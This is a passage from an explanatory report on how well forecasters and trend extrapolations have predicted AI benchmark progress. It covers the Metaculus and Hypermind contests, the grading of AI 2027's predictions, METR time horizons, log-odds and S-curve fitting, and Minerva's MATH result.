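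On another 16 questions, forecasters predicted a number. Eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress (Dillon counted results that were bad for safety as "faster"), so the errors did not lean in one direction. But the forecasters were much too confident, since only two of the 16 results fell in their middle 50% range, when about eight should have.

The last seven questions asked when something would happen, and six of the seven events came earlier than forecast. This is weak evidence of underprediction because a question about a date resolves only when the event happens, so the questions about late events were still open. Dillon looked at all 41 date questions on the site. Forecasters had given 11 of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Those probabilities implied that nearly six of the 11 would happen, at a minimum, but four had. Three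 of the other 30 events had also happened, but he knew only that each had a chance below 25%, so it is hard to judge whether three was more or fewer than forecasters expected.

Dillon called all this weak evidence that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. Some of the shortfall had little to do with AI capabilities. On some questions nobody seemed to have tried to beat the record, and on another somebody met the target but did not submit the result to a journal, although the rules required it.

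### The tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts. The 111 questions had lead times from a few months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Besides benchmark scores, the questions covered computing power, the number of papers in various branches of AI, and economic indicators such as the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

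In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy took Metaculus' combined forecast when each question closed and calculated the percentile of that forecast at which the actual result fell. He reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always meant that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. He then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual spread of percentiles and the even spread expected of a calibrated forecaster.

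The test found no evidence of bias when all 69 questions were pooled. The largest gap was about 13 percentage points, and with this many questions a gap has to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A moderate bias could therefore have gone undetected.

The picture changes when the questions are split by type:

| Type of question | Questions | Results above the median forecast | Average outcome percentile |
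|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 20 | 63rd |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 37th |
| Computing power | 10 | 2 | 24th |
| Number of papers | 17 | 2 | 23rd |
| All | 69 | 27 | 44th |

(Four more benchmark results were almost exactly at the median.)

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated every other category, although the error on economic indicators was small enough to be chance. They expected graphics chips in January 2022 to deliver three times as much performance per dollar as the chips did. That forecast was too high because a shortage and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up prices. Forecasters also expected 19% more papers on language processing in 2021 than researchers posted, apparently because they assumed exponential growth would continue. Their median forecast for the largest amount of computing power used to train an AI system by February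 2023 was 81% too high.

Prieto doubted that some of these questions measured AI progress. The supercomputers in the rankings the tournament used mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of papers posted in six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Overestimating such things does not show that forecasters also overestimate what AI systems can do, so the benchmark questions matter most here.

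### Small errors on established tests

The 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 tests and indices, because the organisers asked about most of them for two or three dates. Seven of the 13 concerned image recognition, five concerned language, and one was the video game Montezuma's Revenge. If the questions were independent, the average percentile of 63 would have a 95% interval from about 52 to 74, which only just excludes the 50 expected of an unbiased forecaster. The questions were not independent, so the evidence of bias is weaker than it would be if they were.

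The errors were also small in points. The worst miss on any test with a percentage scale was 5.3 points, on a test of labelling every part of a photograph, compared with a miss of 37.6 points on MATH in 2022. Many results fell at high percentiles of the forecasts mainly because the forecasts were narrow. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, forecasters gave a 50% chance that the June 2021 record would be between 57.3 and 57.6. The record was 58.7, so a miss of 1.3 points put the result at the 97th percentile.

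Underprediction also shrank as lead time grew. On average, benchmark outcomes fell at the 77th percentile of forecasters' distributions for questions due in June 2021, the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023. For the earliest date, forecasters often expected the current record to stand, and then a new paper beat it. For the latest date, they expected steady gains, which did not happen on some tests. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94% on all three dates, while forecasters had expected 91.9% by 2023. Researchers may have lost interest in some of these tests. Several of the 2023 questions also excluded models that had trained on extra data, which kept the official record down.

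Prieto measured accuracy with a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast spread evenly over the question's range earns zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Neither lead time nor the number of forecasters made a difference to accuracy. However, every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding people to a crowd that large usually helps little.

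That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI forecasts, because many of these questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread. For comparison, a perfect forecast of the total of two dice does so only two times in three. Metaculus's own review of 152 resolved AI questions also found that its forecasts were better than chance but worse than its average on other subjects.

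An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, gave a similar result. Prieto found no bias in the answers that top Metaculus users and experts on AI safety gave to the 34 questions that had resolved. These questions may overlap with the ones Dillon counted, so the two results may not be fully independent.

### Why a mixed set can hide a large error

Defenders of the persistence view can reply that the tournament included none of the tests on which forecasters made the large misses. Forecasting on the resolved questions ended by about April 2021, before anyone had forecast MATH or MMLU for Hypermind, and the last benchmark questions came due in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. Prieto noted that most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. The tests were mostly well-established ones on which records rose by a point or two at a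 time. The record on MATH was much lower, which left far more room for a jump.

The pooled test could hardly have detected such a jump. If the tournament had included five more questions with results at the 99th percentile, roughly what happened with MATH, the average percentile over all questions would have risen from 44 to 47, closer to the 50 of an unbiased forecaster. These five severe underpredictions would have made the forecasts look less biased by offsetting overestimates of chip prices and paper counts.

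The tournament is good evidence against the claim that people underestimate everything about AI. It is much weaker evidence about new and difficult tests of language models, where forecasters in the later contests made their largest errors. Results on its five language tests were at the 57th percentile on average, only slightly above the middle. But those tests measured skills such as reading comprehension and predicting the next word, and the rules for some excluded the large general-purpose models that later set the records on MATH and MMLU.

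### A scenario that ran ahead of events

More recent evidence of overprediction comes from people who expected AI to advance very fast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might develop until it surpassed humans, with numbers for many of the steps. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each one a multiplier, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

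| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two versions of the predicted curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group's overall figure was about 65% of the predicted pace, but that number depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first and then across categories. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

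AI 2027's clearest miss on a benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. The record was 72% when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. The record rose by only 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted pace. In July 2025, wingspan (2025) complained on LessWrong, in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, that progress was behind the scenario. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, mostly agreed, and explained that "mid-2025" meant the end of August. The record was still below 85% at the end of December, so the forecast would have missed even with a deadline four months later.

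The time horizon forecast is harder to judge because the published graph contained an error. Progress matched a central curve from the forecasting model but fell well behind the curve on the graph, which is what readers saw.

In August 2026 the group revised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from the new grading, which left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Among the remaining predictions, events were furthest behind on public attention to AI and on how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors blamed the latter largely on their starting estimate for early 2025, which AI Futures Project staff later thought had been too high. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

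Three months later, there was a surprise in the opposite direction on the same subject. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

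METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot check the estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. The estimate also measures speed by scores on well-specified tests.

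Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks this kind of measurement is the problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he used data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. If he is right, forecasts can be too low on test scores and too high on practical work at the same time. Prieto's 2023 results fit this pattern, with surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks and slower change elsewhere, although he had reservations about it.

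### A scenario is not a median forecast

The grading of the AI 2027 scenario is weaker evidence of overprediction than it looks. Kokotajlo and colleagues have said that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI might take decades longer than expected but can't arrive much earlier than a date only two years away. Anyone whose forecast is skewed this way should expect events to lag behind the most likely path more often than not.

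In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group began writing. Lifland's own median for AI matching the best human programmers was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would lead to a similar but slightly easier milestone in mid-2027. At that pace, the scenario would have been too fast, but Lifland's median would have been too slow by years.

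Company leaders are perhaps better examples of people whose actual forecasts had progress coming too fast. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone else expected progress to be too slow, suggests that readers should have assumed that whatever those leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. He calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, but 18 months is three times as long as they predicted.

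The SWE-bench Verified prediction is still evidence of overestimation despite these objections, because it gave a specific score for a specific date, and because respondents to AI Digest's survey, who gave median forecasts rather than a scenario, also overestimated the score on that test.

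## The case for extrapolating trends instead of asking people

People who expected fast progress set their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified too high, and people who doubted language models set theirs for FrontierMath too low. Forecasters can rely less on such expectations by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it to the date in question.

Extrapolating trends is much cheaper than paying a panel of experts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on a common scale with a calculation that usually takes a few seconds. Anyone with the data behind a published curve can also change an assumption and see how far the forecast moves, whereas most of Hypermind's entrants left no reasoning to examine.

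A forecast calculated directly from past scores also doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is plausible, so neither Steinhardt's disbelief at the 2021 forecasts for MATH nor a panelist's doubt that language models can do complex mathematics can lower it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that similar methods have worked reasonably well elsewhere, as with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The main limitation it identifies is that a trend line assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

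Extrapolating a trend still requires some judgment, because the forecaster has to choose the scale, the data and the starting date. On MATH, changing only the starting date could move a one-year forecast from 83% to 100%.

### Straight lines in points and in log-odds

The simplest method assumes that a score rises by the same number of percentage points every month:

$$p(t) = p_0 + s\,t$$

Here p₀ is the latest score, s is the past gain per month and t is the number of months ahead. Steinhardt's first calculation for MATH used this method. The formula can work over short periods in the middle of the range, but it can also predict scores above 100%. At his rate of 2.9 points a month, the MATH record would have passed 100% before the end of 2023.

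Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds for a score p are p/(1 − p), the number of problems a system solves for each one it misses, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which takes a score from 2% to 5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. A forecaster converts the past scores to log-odds and draws a straight line ℓ(t) = ℓ₀ + r t through them. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

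Some evidence suggests that log-odds are also the better scale when researchers replace a test with a harder one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the scores of six systems on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a scale where the harder test lowers every system's score by the same amount, a line relating the two sets of scores has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentage points. With only six systems, though, the comparison could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by about 25% or more.

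Extrapolating log-odds works badly when scores are very low. Suppose the record on a 100-problem test rises from 1% to 2% in six months. A straight line through the log-odds of those scores reaches 50% after another 2.8 years. If the second score had been 3%, a difference of one problem, the line would reach 50% in about 1.6 years. A score of 0% has no log-odds, so nobody could have drawn such a line for most systems on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro when the expert panel made its forecasts.

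### One line through two MATH scores

The record on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3% between the first contest and its first resolution date, a gain of 2.61 in log-odds (from −2.60 to 0.01). What would a forecaster have predicted for June 2023 by continuing this trend?

The answer depends on when the rise began. Hypermind opened its contest in August 2021, when the record was 6.9%, but *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* dates that score to 5 March 2021. Either date is defensible because the record did not change in between.

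| Line starts from | Forecast for June 2023, line in points | Forecast for June 2023, line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2021 | 83% | 88% |
| Mid-August 2021 | 100% | 95% |

(Steinhardt's own figure was 85.1%, because he used a slightly higher monthly gain than the exact dates give.)

The result was 69.6%, so all four forecasts were 13 to 30 points too high. The record rose by 0.8 units of log-odds that year, while the two log-odds lines were based on gains of 2.0 and 3.0.

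The lines failed mainly because the two scores came from systems built in different ways. In log-odds, moving from the old record to PaLM, the general-purpose model behind Minerva, added 0.26, the extra mathematical training added 1.66 and majority voting added 0.69. About 90% of the rise therefore came from the last two changes, which were one-time gains. Extending the lines meant assuming that researchers would find gains as large within a year.

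Someone who expected no further changes of this kind, and extrapolated only the 0.26 units from the better general model, would have predicted about 55%. That is 14 points too low, because OpenAI's researchers found other improvements. The actual score was between the two extremes, and two data points were not enough to predict where. Steinhardt's guess that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed gave 71% with progress measured in percentage points. The same guess in log-odds, starting in March 2021, would have given 77%.

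The log-odds line looks better over a longer period. By January 2025 the record on Barnett's Metaculus question was 94.8%, about 18 months after the date for which the steeper line had predicted 95%. From March 2021 to January 2025, the record gained about 1.4 log-odds units a year, if the different questions counted the same scores. But even a forecaster who had known that long-run rate in July 2022, after the record had jumped, would have predicted 81% for the following June, which was 11 points too high.

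In 2021, before Minerva, trend extrapolation would have been useless because MATH had only one record score and fitting a line requires at least two.

### Curves with a fitted ceiling

A straight line in log-odds assumes that the best possible score is 100%. The real maximum may be lower, for instance because some of the official answers are wrong. A more general S-curve therefore includes the ceiling L as a quantity to estimate:

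$$p(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-(a t+b)}}$$

The fit then finds the values of L, a and b that bring the curve closest to the past scores. When L = 100%, the curve is equivalent to the log-odds line.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. Suppose a record rises from 40% to 70% in a year. The curve predicts 89% for the following year if the ceiling is 100%, and 78% if it is 80%. Both curves pass exactly through the first two scores, so those scores aren't enough to choose between them. The ceiling can be estimated from scores only once progress has started to slow, and by then a forecast of the ceiling is much less useful.

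*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits such curves to record scores on several tests. The estimated ceilings are 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best-fitting curve has a ceiling of 104%. No system can score above 100%, so the scores showed too little slowing to locate the ceiling.

The MMLU result is weaker than it looks. The study compares curves using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. On MMLU, the S-curve scored 25.9 and a straight line scored 27.0, a negligible difference, and there were only seven record scores. The fit is therefore weak evidence that MMLU scores had been levelling off, and even weaker evidence that they would stop at 94%. On GPQA Diamond, the S-curve did clearly better, scoring 16.7 against the straight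 line's 29.6.

### Forecasting from computing power

Time does not itself improve AI systems, so some researchers fit scores to a cause of progress instead. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a system. Ho and colleagues write

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where C is a system's general capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Then they calculated b for the leading systems and measured how fast it rose.

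Their average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.30 units a year. The whole frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so compute and methods each contributed roughly half. A forecaster can use these figures to estimate the effect of a change in either. If developers only doubled their training compute each year, for example, capability would rise by about 0.41 units a year.

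The estimates are very uncertain. Across LLaMA generations, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. If k is 0.12, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 20 a year, compared with a factor of 4 if k is 0.20.

The larger obstacle is missing data. Costa examined the public record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, which outsiders cannot download, 19 had no estimate of training compute, including all those from 2026. All 35 open systems had an estimate, but METR had not measured the time horizon of any of them. Only seven systems had both figures, so a regression of time horizon on compute would have seven data points, mostly from older systems. The gaps also aren't random, because they depend on which developers publish and when.

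### Forecasting from other tests

Forecasters can also combine many benchmarks into one measure, extrapolate its trend, and convert the result back into a score on a single benchmark. This helps because a new benchmark often saturates within a year or two, which leaves too few scores to fit a reliable curve.

Ho and colleagues assume that a system's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the system's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

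$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

A system scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope α differs between benchmarks and is larger when the tasks are all about equally hard. The model was fitted to 1,324 scores. If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, the score on every benchmark follows a straight line in log-odds that rises by 0.55α a year. The log-odds line is therefore a special case of this model. Under the model, some benchmarks move from low to high scores faster than others because their α is larger.

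It predicts known scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation between systems on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It fails where developers specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, its predictions were too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all of their scores are still close to zero. A forecaster who used those estimates would expect progress on the hardest tests to come later than it does.

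A simpler version predicts one test directly from another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this for GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, using 34 systems released by March 2026:

$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

The typical error was 8.2 points, and the 95% prediction interval extended 16.2 points on either side. A system that scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified should therefore score about 87% on GPQA, with an interval from 71% to 104%, although scores cannot exceed 100%. Results again differed by developer, with Google's systems averaging 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's 6.9 points below it. But Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released after the March cutoff, was 2.9 points above the line, so correcting for the developer would have made that prediction worse.

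Extrapolation is far more accurate inside a single training run, where the developer, the data and the method stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates stand-ins for benchmark scores, which take little compute to measure, from earlier to later stages of training. For SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, the normalised average error was 0.035, and the extrapolation explained 97% of the variation. People outside the laboratories rarely have such data for a leading system, and contest questions concern systems that developers have not yet started to train.

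### A backtest and its forecasts for 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods, applying each to old data and checking it against what came next. According to the paper, an earlier study by David Owen (2024) found that training compute predicted average performance over a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual tasks.

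Pimpale and colleagues used 38 language models and six benchmarks, including the hardest MATH problems, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They divided the models into four groups by release date. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. They counted only the leading models in each test group.

Two of the methods used an S-curve to predict a score directly from either the release date or the training compute. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score. One measure was Elo, a rating from the website Chatbot Arena, where users compare two systems' answers and choose the better one. The other was the first principal component, the single number that best summarises a system's results on many tests.

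| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

(The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

The choice of method more than doubled the error, from 8.2 to 19.7 points. The exact ranking of the methods is less reliable because few leading models were available for the test. Some test periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

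Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026 by predicting Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo. They chose this method over the more accurate one because nearly all leading systems had an Elo rating, while many lacked the other scores. Their paper appeared in February 2025, so the record scores at the end of that year, which Epoch AI later reviewed, are a fair check on the forecasts.

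| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high and the one for Cybench 16 points too low, errors in the same directions as those of the AI Digest survey's respondents. The RE-Bench forecast was also too low, but that comparison is less fair because Pimpale and colleagues had results only from simple set-ups and warned that the forecast might be too conservative. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result came about a year before their central date but inside that very wide interval.

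Scores also depended heavily on how much effort people put into getting the best from a system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with Pimpale and colleagues' own simple software, and 62.2% with the best public software. They therefore made a second set of forecasts using only their simple software, which lowered the SWE-bench Verified forecast from 87% to 54%. The trend in published scores partly reflects improvements in the software around the models, which may not continue at the same pace as improvements in the models.

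They had also warned that nearly all their data came from before the first reasoning models. That probably explains part of why the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low, but it cannot explain why the SWE-bench Verified score was lower than forecast.

### Exponential growth of a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, so a forecaster can extend it without an S-curve. METR calculates it in two steps. It first estimates how a system's success rate p falls as tasks get longer, again using log-odds:

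$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The success rate is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, which gives a horizon of $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For an 80% success rate, the right-hand side must equal 1.39, so the horizon is shorter.

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon h against the release date d:

$$\ln h = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d$$

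If the natural logarithm of a quantity rises in a straight line over time with slope β₁, the quantity grows exponentially and doubles every ln 2 / β₁. METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data supported a plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems and found that the inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

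That comparison unfairly favours the S-curve. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves and measured the errors on that scale, where the few longest horizons dominate. They acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable. They tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it. They said their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

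Later measurements contradicted the simple S-curve within months. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The record was still under five hours in January 2026, so the curve's height at its June 2025 inflection point must have been below five hours and its ceiling below ten. In May 2026, METR published a horizon of at least 16 hours for the Mythos preview.

The time-horizon scale is a further problem for forecasters. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes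 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a system whose horizon rises from 4 to 30 minutes gains nearly three doublings from what may be a small improvement in ability, so the doubling time over that range poorly predicts the pace over the next. METR also used an expert's estimate instead of timed attempts for the length of 29% of the tasks.

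METR's revision of its task set may also have changed the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who combined the old and new figures without correcting for this could mistake the effect of the revision for a change in the speed of progress.

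### New training methods and the choice of period

Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line to the capability of leading systems up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared, and extended it for a year. The line was slightly too low. Every system that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging because they deliberately chose the least favourable moment for the line.

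The MATH line had been too high because it spanned a change of method, while this one was too low because it ended just before a change. Ge and colleagues offer a theory of how such changes can add up to a steady trend. They model overall capability as the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, and prove that this product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last technology levels off. The trend therefore continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive in time. When they fitted a version with two technologies, general training levelled off first, and the inflection point for reasoning was on 6 June 2026. The Mythos measurement rules out the single S-curve but not this version, because it came before that date.

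A forecaster who wants to allow for such changes can fit the line only to recent data, but then has to decide where recent data begins. In Ho and colleagues' series the pace changed in April 2024:

| Period used | Gain in capability per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.35 units | 1.1 units |
| All leading systems | 0.55 units | 1.65 units |
| After April 2024 | 0.69 units | 2.1 units |

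GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4, so the three lines predict 1, 1.5, or 2 more improvements of that size in three years.

The choice matters even more for time horizons, because the growth is exponential. METR's researchers found signs that the doubling time had shortened from seven months to four during 2024. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 64-fold with a four-month one. The change is more credible because both series sped up in the same year, although many of the same systems appear in both.

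Forecasters could wait for statistical evidence that the pace has changed before switching to a shorter period. Ho and colleagues tested this on artificial data, and their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace never changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the noisier cases. On the real data, it estimated that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of two they required to call it an acceleration.

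## Why the first forecasts were so low

Entrants in the first contest had no trend line for MATH, and their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, against a result of 50.3%. Later organisers could correct this error if it came from the contest's design or a lack of information, but it should recur whenever a test looks hard if entrants simply didn't believe that a computer would soon do hard mathematics.

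### The contest's rules and software

Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, entered the contest and wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD [standard deviation] so low???" The software also accepted only a curve with a single peak, whereas Metaculus lets forecasters combine several curves.

Suppose an entrant thought the MATH record would probably be about 12%, but saw a 10% chance that some new method would raise it to around 40%. She would need a curve with 90% of its weight in a hump at 12% (standard deviation 4 points) and the other 10% in a wider hump at 40% (standard deviation 10 points). Its median is 12.6%, its 95th percentile is 40%, and the actual result of 50.3% is at about the 98.5th percentile. If she can enter only one narrow hump with the same median, her 95th percentile falls to 19%.

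So the limits could explain why entrants seemed to think a score above 20% was almost impossible, but not why their median was 12.7%.

Lifland calls his MATH forecast "quite poor" and doesn't blame the software, because he had not made his distribution as wide as it allowed. He would have given more weight to high scores if he could have added a second peak, but he is 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he thinks there is a 40% chance that wider limits would have put the result inside his 90% interval.

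Hypermind also displayed the current record next to each question. A forecaster who entered both this contest and the XPT suspected that the display pulled uninformed entrants' estimates down. If so, forecasts should have stayed close to the displayed score on every question, but the same entrants expected MATH to reach 52% by 2025, more than seven times the record at the time, and overestimated CIFAR-10 under attack. AI Digest showed its respondents the current records too, and they overestimated SWE-bench Verified. Hypermind had no comparison group that forecast without the display, so it may still have had some effect on the one-year forecasts.

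Outdated forecasts are an even weaker explanation for the 2022 miss. Entrants had only about six weeks to forecast, and the published MATH record did not change until Minerva. Outdated forecasts might explain Hypermind's low median for MMLU in July 2022. One reader asked Steinhardt whether that figure included forecasts from the previous year that nobody had updated.

The effect of pay is easier to test, because Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. He paid them about $2,500 in total, at a high hourly rate, while Hypermind's entrants earned an average of $20 per benchmark and date. Samotsvety also used different software, which allowed a curve of any shape.

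The better-paid forecasters, who had no limits on their probability curves, expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd did. They gave about a one-in-four chance to a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026, so their median was below 50.3%. The Hypermind median was 52% for a date at least half a year earlier. A score of 50.3% in 2026 would not have astonished the better-paid forecasters, but a model reached it four years before then.

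Lifland and Samotsvety are not fully independent checks, because he was a member of the group by September 2022 and may have contributed to its forecast. His contest result does show how widely entrants shared the error. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly better than average, despite missing badly on two questions. (Steinhardt counted only 60 to 70 participants, perhaps because many people answered only some of the questions.)

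### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Google's researchers trained PaLM further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took a vote among many answers.

For the extra training, Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 38.5 billion tokens of technical text, slightly more than half of it from scientific papers and the rest from web pages containing formulas. They removed most of the formatting code from the web pages but kept the mathematical notation, so that a formula such as E = mc² stayed intact. A model trained on such text can learn how writers get from one line of a calculation to the next.

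For the MATH test, the model first received four sample problems with full solutions. It then wrote out its own solution before giving an answer, so it could use the result of each step in the next.

Voting works because there are usually more ways to get a problem wrong than right. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and otherwise gives one of seven wrong answers, each 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but in 64 attempts the correct answer will appear about 19 times and each wrong answer about six times, so the most common answer is almost always correct. Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 attempts gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from a much larger number.

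They tried this at three model sizes. A model's size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that it learns in training.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest version was about a twentieth the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It still beat the Hypermind median of 12.7% without voting, and scored twice that with voting. Google could therefore have beaten the forecast with a model no larger than those of 2020, though it needed a larger one to reach 50.3%.

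PaLM received the same four worked examples and scored only 8.8% at its largest size, so written reasoning was of little use without mathematical training. But the table has no score for a mathematically trained model that answered immediately, so it doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

### What forecasters could have known in 2021

In 2021, most of what anyone knew about AI performance on MATH came from the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In it, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if scores kept rising with size as they had so far.

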